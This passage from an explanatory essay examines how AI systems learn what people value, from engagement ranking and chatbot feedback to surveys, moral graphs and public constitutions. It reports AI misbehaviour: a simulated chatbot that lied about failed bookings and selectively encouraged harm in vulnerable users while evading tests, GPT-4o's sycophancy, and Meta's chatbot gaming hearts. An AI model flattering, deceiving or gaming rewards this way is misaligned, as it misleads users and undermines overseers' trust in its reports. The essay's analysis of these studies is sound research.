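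The table shows the algorithm's effect compared with the chronological feed. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
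| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than without it. When asked, however, people favoured the ranking only slightly overall and disfavoured it on politics. Engagement was therefore some evidence of what people valued, but it was misleading on politics, the subject that made them angriest.

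Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People may really want such a feed, or their answers may be biased in a different way. There were also very few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them.

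The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study measured only their immediate reactions. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which followed people for up to three months, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between parties.

### Why longer sessions can leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform could produce such results even if it cared only about its users' welfare and not about selling advertising. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

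Their model gives each user two decision-makers. An impulsive one continues whenever the last item was tempting enough, which happens with probability p. When it wasn't, a reflective one decides whether to stay. The reflective one gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item the interest survives with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A session therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps going on impulse, for p/(1 − p) items on average, and loses W on each. Adding the phases gives

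expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective side foresees this and the user never opens the app. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Temptation to continue, p | Items before interest ends | Expected session length | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
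| 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 10 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| 0 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Session length alone can't distinguish a platform that makes its content more tempting from one that makes it more interesting. When content becomes more tempting, sessions grow from 10 items to 19, and then the user suddenly leaves. When it becomes more interesting, as in the last row, sessions also reach 19 items, but users benefit nineteen times as much.

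More tempting content may also be more valuable. In one of the paper's examples, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge, so the platform needs other evidence to tell which kind of content it has. Return visits could provide this evidence, because in the model the reflective side decides whether to open the app. Milli and colleagues cite a 2024 recommender built on this idea. But people also open apps out of habit, so return visits are only somewhat better evidence. The model also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann say that normative assumptions of this kind can't be derived from behaviour.

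### How ratings enter the training of chatbots

To make a chatbot, developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text, then use human judgements to shape how it responds. In the usual method, paid annotators compare pairs of answers. A second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns to predict which answer they would choose, usually with the two-option form of the Boltzmann model. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

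Annotators follow written guidelines and may not want the same things as the people who use the product. For that reason Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on the hearts that users can attach to messages. About one message in 1,000 gets a heart, but 10% of the million messages the researchers collected had one. They used these messages to train a model to predict whether a message would get a heart. They had some reason to think hearts meant satisfaction, because new users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of their first day's messages had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

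They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

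People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes in reply to a greeting. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

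The 28% increase means that the number of messages that got a heart rose from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.3 in 1,000. Training treated every message without a heart as a failure, although most users who didn't give one had probably just read the answer and moved on.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users or agree with them. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

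Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because the users had liked the update.

OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems even when users rated them well.

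OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the problem, so the episode doesn't clearly show the effect of ratings. The trial before release is stronger evidence, because users who compared versions preferred the one that the company withdrew days later. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, also says that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

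### Experiments on flattery and manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown in simulation how much worse this could get. The researchers repeatedly trained a small chatbot on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one task the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. When the researchers removed harmful conversations from the training data, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

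In another task, which resembled therapy, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged drug use or violence. Their background stories suggested that they were easily led. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change.

The experiment shows that a harmful pattern can survive in training when very few users reward it, and that good average behaviour is weak evidence that the pattern is absent. It can't show how common such users are, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harm.

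Since the GPT-4o episode, researchers have measured how people respond to flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did, even when the users described deception or other harm. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, detailed in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who were flattered rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, so it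 doesn't show how many later apologised or which answer they would prefer a month later.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million everyday conversations with the company's chatbot Claude for cases where it might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over actions that depend on their values. Even the most common kind of severe case, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

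In some conversations the harm seemed to have happened already, and the ratings depended on whether the user had noticed. People who regretted sending a message Claude had written for them gave low ratings, while those who had apparently come to believe something false gave higher ratings than average. A rating can correct a chatbot's mistake only if the user notices it before rating.

A trained chatbot doesn't necessarily drift towards what users reward. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts and had the model choose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from had little effect on the rate of harmful ones, so this model neither shared the apparent tilt in users' ratings nor corrected for it.

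### Reading faces

People also react without meaning to tell a machine anything. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether a machine could learn a task from the faces of people watching it. This is hard because a smile can mean pleasure, encouragement or frustration, and may come before or after the event it relates to.

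The researchers solved this by starting with a task in which they knew what the watchers wanted. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for collecting a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to want it to do well. The researchers said they were recording the watchers' reactions, but not that a machine would learn from them. Software extracted head movements and facial muscle activity from the video, and a neural network learned to predict from these which of the three events had just occurred. The network's input included nothing about the taxi itself, so it could in principle work with other tasks.

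Reading the faces was hard even for people. When the six researchers tried to rank the three events from the recordings, only one did clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance on recordings it hadn't seen. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi started with no information about which events were good and updated its estimates from each watcher's face. It did better than a taxi driving at random in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven its final best guess was a reward function that leads to the best driving.

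The researchers then applied the network to the reactions of people watching a robot arm sort cans into a recycling bin. They averaged its readings across all the watchers to rank eight of the robot's attempts. The agreement with the true ranking was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and random guessing averages 0. This is encouraging for such a different task, but the watchers came from the group whose faces had trained the network, and the result depended on combining all their reactions.

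The watchers sat alone in a quiet room with nothing else to look at. At home, a robot would first have to work out whether someone was frowning at it or at their phone. The researchers also gave the watchers a goal by paying them, so the experiment showed that faces can reveal how well things are going when the goal is already known, but it didn't discover what people value. Cui and colleagues warn that others could use the method without people's consent, for example to make political messages more persuasive by watching how people react to them.

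### Values in chatbot conversations

Conversations seem to offer richer evidence than clicks or faces, because people explain what they want and why. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, analysed 308,210 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025, leaving out those that were mainly factual. They were chiefly interested in the values Claude expressed, but they also used a language model to list the values users expressed. It found 2,483 of them. The most common were:

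| Value expressed by users | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% |
| Efficiency | 2.6% |
| Clarity | 2.2% |
| Professionalism | 1.5% |
| Directness | 1.5% |

Thoroughness, clear communication, accuracy, simplicity and precision complete the top ten. Most of these sound like instructions for a piece of writing. Someone who asks for a clear, professional email has shown what they want from an email, and someone with very different values might ask for the same thing. Few people need to mention family, faith or fairness to get help with a document, so the absence of these values from the top ten is poor evidence that users care little about them.

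To protect privacy, the researchers counted only values that users stated explicitly. If someone planning a family reunion said they wanted to strengthen family bonds, the method would record "family bonds". If they only asked about a cheap campsite, it would not infer that they wanted poorer relatives to be able to come. By this standard, 54.9% of the conversations contained no user values. A less cautious method would find more, but it would need a model of why people ask for things, with the problems that involves.

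The regrets that Sharma and colleagues found may be better evidence of values than any list of words. In about 50 cases, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and then made remarks such as "it wasn't me". In such remarks, users compare what they did with their sense of who they are. But such evidence is rare, and the researchers saw only single conversations, so they missed any regret that came later.

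### Silent users, moods and provoked reactions

Each of these methods learns only from people who use the system and react to it. Differences in how often people react can reverse the result. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users enjoy flattery and give a thumbs-up to 2% of flattering answers. The other 70% dislike it, but they usually close the window and give a thumbs-down to only 0.2%. Then 81% of the ratings for flattering answers are positive, although most users dislike them.

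People who don't use the system at all are even harder to learn about. Participants in the Twitter audit had to use the site at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts, so the data left out anyone who had quit because of the anger or had never joined. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the most engaged users, so their heavy use looks like enthusiasm until they leave.

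Reactions can also reflect people's moods rather than their values. Someone who has had a good day may send a heart in response to almost anything, and a watcher may scowl at a robot because of a headache. Moods would average out over millions of reactions if they were unrelated to what the system did, but they don't when the system can cause them. Meta's chatbot got more hearts partly by becoming more cheerful, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

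If a system can get a thumbs-up from people with opposite values by flattering them all, the thumbs-up has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it is almost no evidence about their values. A system trained to get more reactions will tend to learn tactics like this. Developers could protect some evidence from these tactics by showing a random sample of users content that the system didn't choose. But the system's past choices still affect what people ask for. Milli and colleagues used the chronological feed as their baseline because it reflected users' own decisions about whom to follow, though they note that people often follow accounts the algorithm has shown them.

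## Asking people what they value

An AI can ask people about anything, including situations that nobody has faced yet, whereas clicks, purchases and facial expressions cover only what people have had the chance to react to. People can also give reasons for their answers. But an AI that takes the answers at face value assumes, among other things, that people can put what they want into words.

### Showing an AI what you want, or telling it

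Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can put their preferences into words. They analysed data from 267 US adults, after excluding 23 who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were useless. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, for example a sure payment or a good chance of a larger one. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. Their bonus could depend on what the agent chose, so they had a reason to write clearly.

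Finally, participants made 13 new choices themselves, and the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict them from different kinds of information:

| What the AI knew about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
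| All 13 choices | 74% |

An AI that knew nothing about the participant scored 65%, so the written instructions added 6 points (71%) and the choices added 9 (74%). Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from hard pairs or from pairs designed to reveal a known kind of inconsistency. Two choices from easy pairs helped less, presumably because nearly everyone chooses the same way on them.

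The AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so the information in those choices can be put into words, but the participants didn't write the right ones. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's, and they tended to use words like "highest" and "chance" where the AI wrote about expected value. The main results were similar when GPT-5.4 replaced Claude, although the instructions GPT-5.4 wrote were no better than the participants' own.

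The advantage of choices came mostly from people who chose inconsistently. Someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the preference shouldn't change under standard economic theory. Each such inconsistency in a participant's early choices lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 for the agent with choices. For participants with no inconsistencies, the two agents did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that inconsistent choosers have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe.

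Participants also chose which agent should act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Most participants picked the agent they expected to do better, but they were often wrong. If designers let users choose how an AI learns about them, users will therefore often choose the worse method.

### Why lotteries may be a poor guide to moral values

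The experiment scored each agent by how well it predicted further choices, which puts instructions at a disadvantage whenever people act against their own principles. If a participant writes "always take the higher average payment" and then keeps choosing a smaller guaranteed payment, the agent with the instructions scores badly. But the participant may endorse the instructions on reflection, and the choices may be the mistake. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences can be unclear when, for example, they are impatient or want to look good.

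People's choices between lotteries are also unusually easy to learn from. The participants saw every option, the options consisted of numbers, nobody else was affected, and the new pairs closely resembled the old ones. Few people have had to decide whether to report a friend's crime, let alone made 13 similar decisions. For many moral questions, an AI will have no relevant choices to learn from, so it will have to rely on what people say. And if people struggle to describe how they choose between two lotteries, they will probably struggle more to describe their obligations to their parents.

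### How the question changes the answer

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) write in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that questionnaires about values often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match what people do in real life. Survey researchers have known some of the reasons for decades.

People's answers can depend on how a question is framed. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same options described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance that everyone would die, and only 22% chose the certain option. An AI that saw only the first survey would confidently infer that most people avoid gambling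 with lives, while one that saw only the second would infer the opposite.

The order of questions also affects the answers. In a 1948 American survey, 36% of respondents were willing to let reporters from communist countries work in the United States. When the interviewers first asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters, the figure was 73%. The earlier question seems to have reminded people that they believe in treating both sides alike. People who have just remembered a principle they hold may give an answer closer to the one they would give on reflection, so the lower figure isn't obviously the unbiased one.

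People also give answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. Suppose 60% of people care about farm animal welfare and say so, and three quarters of the rest claim to care. Then 90% of people answer "yes", and a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.75, or about 1.3, so it raises the probability that the speaker cares from 60% to 67%. A "no" is much stronger evidence, because in this example only people who don't care would say it. Fear of the state can distort answers in the same way, with more at stake for the person answering.

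Another problem with hypothetical questions is that people don't have to act on their answers. They tend to say they would pay more to protect a river than they actually pay when someone collects the money. Liscio and colleagues suggest asking people to explain a particular choice they have made instead of asking how they rank values in general. Context matters because someone who usually puts freedom before safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. Asking about a real choice should make answers less hypothetical, though people can also invent respectable reasons for what they did.

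Asking more people doesn't remove any of these errors, just as watching more lunches couldn't show what the canteen customer preferred.

### One word for several values

Even a sincere and considered answer may not mean what it seems to. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers in which English-speaking online workers in 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

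Most people who wanted truthfulness just used a word like "factual" or "accurate". Those who went into detail wanted different things:

- All sides of a question, so that they could make up their own minds.
- Claims with reliable sources, preferably ones that experts agree on.
- Claims that had been through a process such as peer review or fact-checking.
- Knowledge that is unpopular or politically incorrect.

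Suppose two users ask whether a herbal supplement prevents colds, and most experts think it doesn't. One user wants the experts' conclusion, and the other wants to hear the case that experts dismiss. Both asked for the truth, so an AI that had recorded only the word "truth" couldn't determine which answer either of them wanted.

The same thing happened with bias. Many people wanted a neutral AI, but one complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another of a "woke/liberal" one. Other disagreements were explicit. About 15% of respondents mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't, and one of the objectors called it "very creepy". About 11% mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, and of these, 65% were in favour and 23% against.

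The answers averaged 40 words and came from a longer survey that people typically finished in 13 minutes, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what first came to mind. Nobody asked for forgiveness or meaning in life, but the question was about how a machine should behave, so this is weak evidence of how much people value either. It was also difficult to decide which values an answer expressed. Two people who labelled the same sample had an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

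People often attached conditions as well, for example that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A choice between two answers can't express a condition like that. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* points out another weakness, that chatbots tend to produce answers so alike that picking one reveals little about how people's values differ. The paper provides 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries, using answers deliberately made less alike.

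### Interviews and the moral graph

An interviewer can ask what someone means by a word. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot do this with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation.

Their definition of a value is narrower than the everyday one. A value is a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, where paying attention to them is part of living well and not just a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check whether it is open and whether it is a good place for an intimate talk, but only the second check reflects a value. By this definition "honesty" covers several values, because one honest person pays attention to how strong the evidence is and another to how the listener might misunderstand.

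The procedure, called moral graph elicitation, works as follows:

1. Each participant picks one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used at the US Capitol.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what a chatbot should consider when it replies. If the participant offers a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan protects, when the participant last acted on it, or whom they admire for living by it.
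3. GPT-4 writes a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can edit it until it seems right.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. Other participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the situation it applies to.

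PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, then finds the leading values for each situation. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other values that rank highly. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same thing, and repeating this with each new group.

The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Nearly all participants (97%) finished with a values card, including some who had started from "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph, whether or not others had judged it the wisest. The ranking also seemed to reflect relevant experience. Among women who had considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which rose towards the top of the PageRank order as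 more votes came in but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

These results are encouraging because Americans usually disagree bitterly on this subject, but the procedure may produce some of the agreement. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much a convincing story can sway the votes. Researchers could test this by writing an equally convincing story in which the person changes in the opposite direction. If most people thought that person had become wiser too, the votes would be evidence about the stories rather than the values.

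Participants in an interview can also end up agreeing on a different question from the one that divides them. Someone who thinks abortion is murder and someone who supports abortion rights may both sincerely agree that a chatbot should help a frightened girl find someone with more life experience to talk to. This shared value about how to treat her is useful to a chatbot, but they still disagree about abortion. The project set aside about 4% of conflicts as unresolved, and this figure excludes disagreements that the interviews never recorded.

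The 89.1% may be high partly because the interviewer flattered participants by turning their rough opinions into an attractive card. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer chatbots that flatter them. Participants did seem to learn something about one another, since 75.2% said they had gained respect for the others. But the project didn't train an AI on the graph, so it doesn't show whether people would like how such an AI behaves.

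### A constitution written by 1,000 Americans

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the research organisation the Collective Intelligence Project, trained a model in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They did this by adapting Anthropic's method of Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles called a constitution. An AI, rather than the usual human raters, compares pairs of possible answers by those principles, and the chatbot learns from the comparisons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this more transparent than ratings by paid workers, because anyone can read the principles and argue about them.

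The project replaced the company's principles with ones from the public. The 1,002 participants roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. In total, they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

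Turning these votes into rules took several steps. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that the method couldn't carry out, which left 275 statements. The platform's software then sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group:

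score = P(agree | larger group) × P(agree | smaller group)

The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because the multiplication makes it harder for one group to outvote the other. Two statements with the same overall support can fare differently:

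| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall agreement | Score | In the constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 100% | 60% | 86% | 0.60 | No |

The protection works only for a minority that forms its own opinion group. Suppose 5% of participants have a disability, are spread across both groups, and all object to a statement. If 90% of each group still agrees with it, its score is 0.81 and it goes in.

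Participants agreed more than one might expect. On the typical statement, the gap between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" was about 75 percentage points. But people easily agree on vague statements. Klingefjord and colleagues point to statements from the process such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which people with opposite values could all support. An AI could learn almost nothing about a person's values from a vote for that statement, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

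About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's put more weight on objectivity, on being easy to understand and on adapting to people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
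|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | – |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | – |

Human raters found the models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they slightly preferred the one with Anthropic's constitution, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

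Surprisingly, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers less like the public's, as the last row of the table shows. Huang and colleagues think this is because it followed principles about impartiality and so declined more often to give political opinions. If so, participants wanted a chatbot that doesn't argue for their own views. The procedure measured how they want a chatbot to behave, which isn't the same as what they value. An AI choosing between health spending and tax cuts would learn almost nothing from a constitution that requires it to be balanced.

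The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, a model whose constitution requires answers to be both friendly and objective has no guidance on how to respond when someone wants an opinion on their bad poem.

### Deliberation with an AI mediator

Participants in moral graph elicitation and on Polis respond to one another's contributions but never work out a shared position. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is designed to help people do so. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024, after experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

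Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting procedure combines the predicted rankings to select one. The members criticise this statement in writing, the system revises it in response, and the members vote on the results.

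Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Their opinions also tended to move closer together. The researchers got similar results from a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population. Analysis of the wording suggested that successful statements followed the majority but also took account of the critics' views. The experiments didn't produce rules for an AI.

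Opinions after deliberation are probably better evidence of what people value than opinions before it, in one respect. People have heard objections and had time to think, which brings them nearer to the reflective answer described in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. However, the system selects statements by how strongly it predicts people will endorse them. As with training chatbots on ratings, this favours wording everyone likes, and people can like the same wording while understanding it differently.

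### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

The consultations described so far were research projects. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use public opinion to change the rules for a product. Those rules are in the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English.

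Participants looked at between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. They didn't read the Model Spec. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to represent different opinions about how to respond, which should help avoid answers that are all alike. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so OpenAI could compare the two rankings.

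People's rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret. The Model Spec leaves a lot open, and OpenAI points out that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

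OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted new wording. In the other, an AI proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the AI missed. For example, participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading every explanation by hand wouldn't work with many more people.

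OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest as impractical or contrary to its principles. It updated its guidelines on political content, among others, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Such a review is useful because participants judged one conversation at a time, so they might approve of a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if millions of people received one. But the company also had the last word, and it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

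In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) looked at the reasons behind the rankings. They used criteria that participants in the original study had rated from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). Participants could also add their own criteria. The cleaned data contained 986 requests with about 15 criteria each. The researchers published the full set and a short version that keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request.

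The short version is easier to use, but it can hide disagreement. One request came from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. People disagreed about whether the chatbot should moralise. On average, participants favoured both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral tone that doesn't scold, but neither criterion is in the short list. Its four criteria are to warn about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and not encourage job advertisements aimed at men.

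To test the criteria, 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before, ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria predicted which of two answers the whole crowd ranked higher on average about 75% of the time. So they are a fair guide to this crowd's average preferences, but a weak one to any individual member's.

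### Asking whose values an AI should follow

Researchers can also ask people directly whose values an AI should follow. In a survey of 1,000 Americans before ChatGPT's release, the most popular instruction for a very capable AI was to think through many possible outcomes and take the action it believes is best for society. Asking a wide range of people came second, with about as much support as doing what the users would want if they had a very long time to think. Following the users' present values was less popular, and following the wishes of the company that made the AI came last.

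Related surveys asked about seven ways of settling moral disagreements, including democracy, debates between well-meaning experts and thinking for a long time. Respondents viewed most of them favourably, especially democracy. But on average they also expected each one to lead to the view they already held, so they may have supported these methods because of the result they expected. They were also less sure of good results when the decision-makers were well-meaning AIs, which is hard to reconcile with the most popular answer in the first survey. The wording or context of the questions may explain the difference, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either result.

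### Who answers and who runs the consultation

All these projects recruited people who were online and willing to take part, often for pay. A random sample of 1,000 people normally gives percentages accurate to within about 3 points, but that margin doesn't account for differences between people who join such studies and people who don't. Matching the sample to the population by age and income helps only if people of the same age and income have similar values whether or not they join.

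Huang and colleagues screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial run without the screening had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the screening may have excluded a large part of the public. Those people will live with AI too, and they may be more worried about it or less interested in it. The researchers also couldn't balance the sample by race using the survey company's data.

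The people running a consultation make many decisions that affect the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists ways in which someone could exploit this, in the design of the system or after it is running:

| What they manipulate | In the design | Once the system is running |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values count | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
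| How the system measures values | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| How it combines them | Draw boundaries that favour one side | – |

If an AI follows the combined values of everyone alive, a group can change what the AI does by killing the people who disagree, and nothing in the rule itself discourages this. Past atrocities have the same effect, even though nobody committed them to influence an AI. Baum gives the example of Indigenous peoples, whose values would carry less weight today because of genocide.

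Participants themselves could also manipulate the result, though less drastically, and the rule for combining answers determines how much damage they can do. Liscio and colleagues warn that when a rule protects minorities by making the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible, a single false answer can change the outcome. Suppose 99 people rate the importance of privacy at 8 out of 10 and one person rates it at 6. The rule gives 7, halfway between the extremes. If the one person claims to rate it at 4, the rule gives 6, which is what that person wanted. The same false answer would hardly change a plain average.

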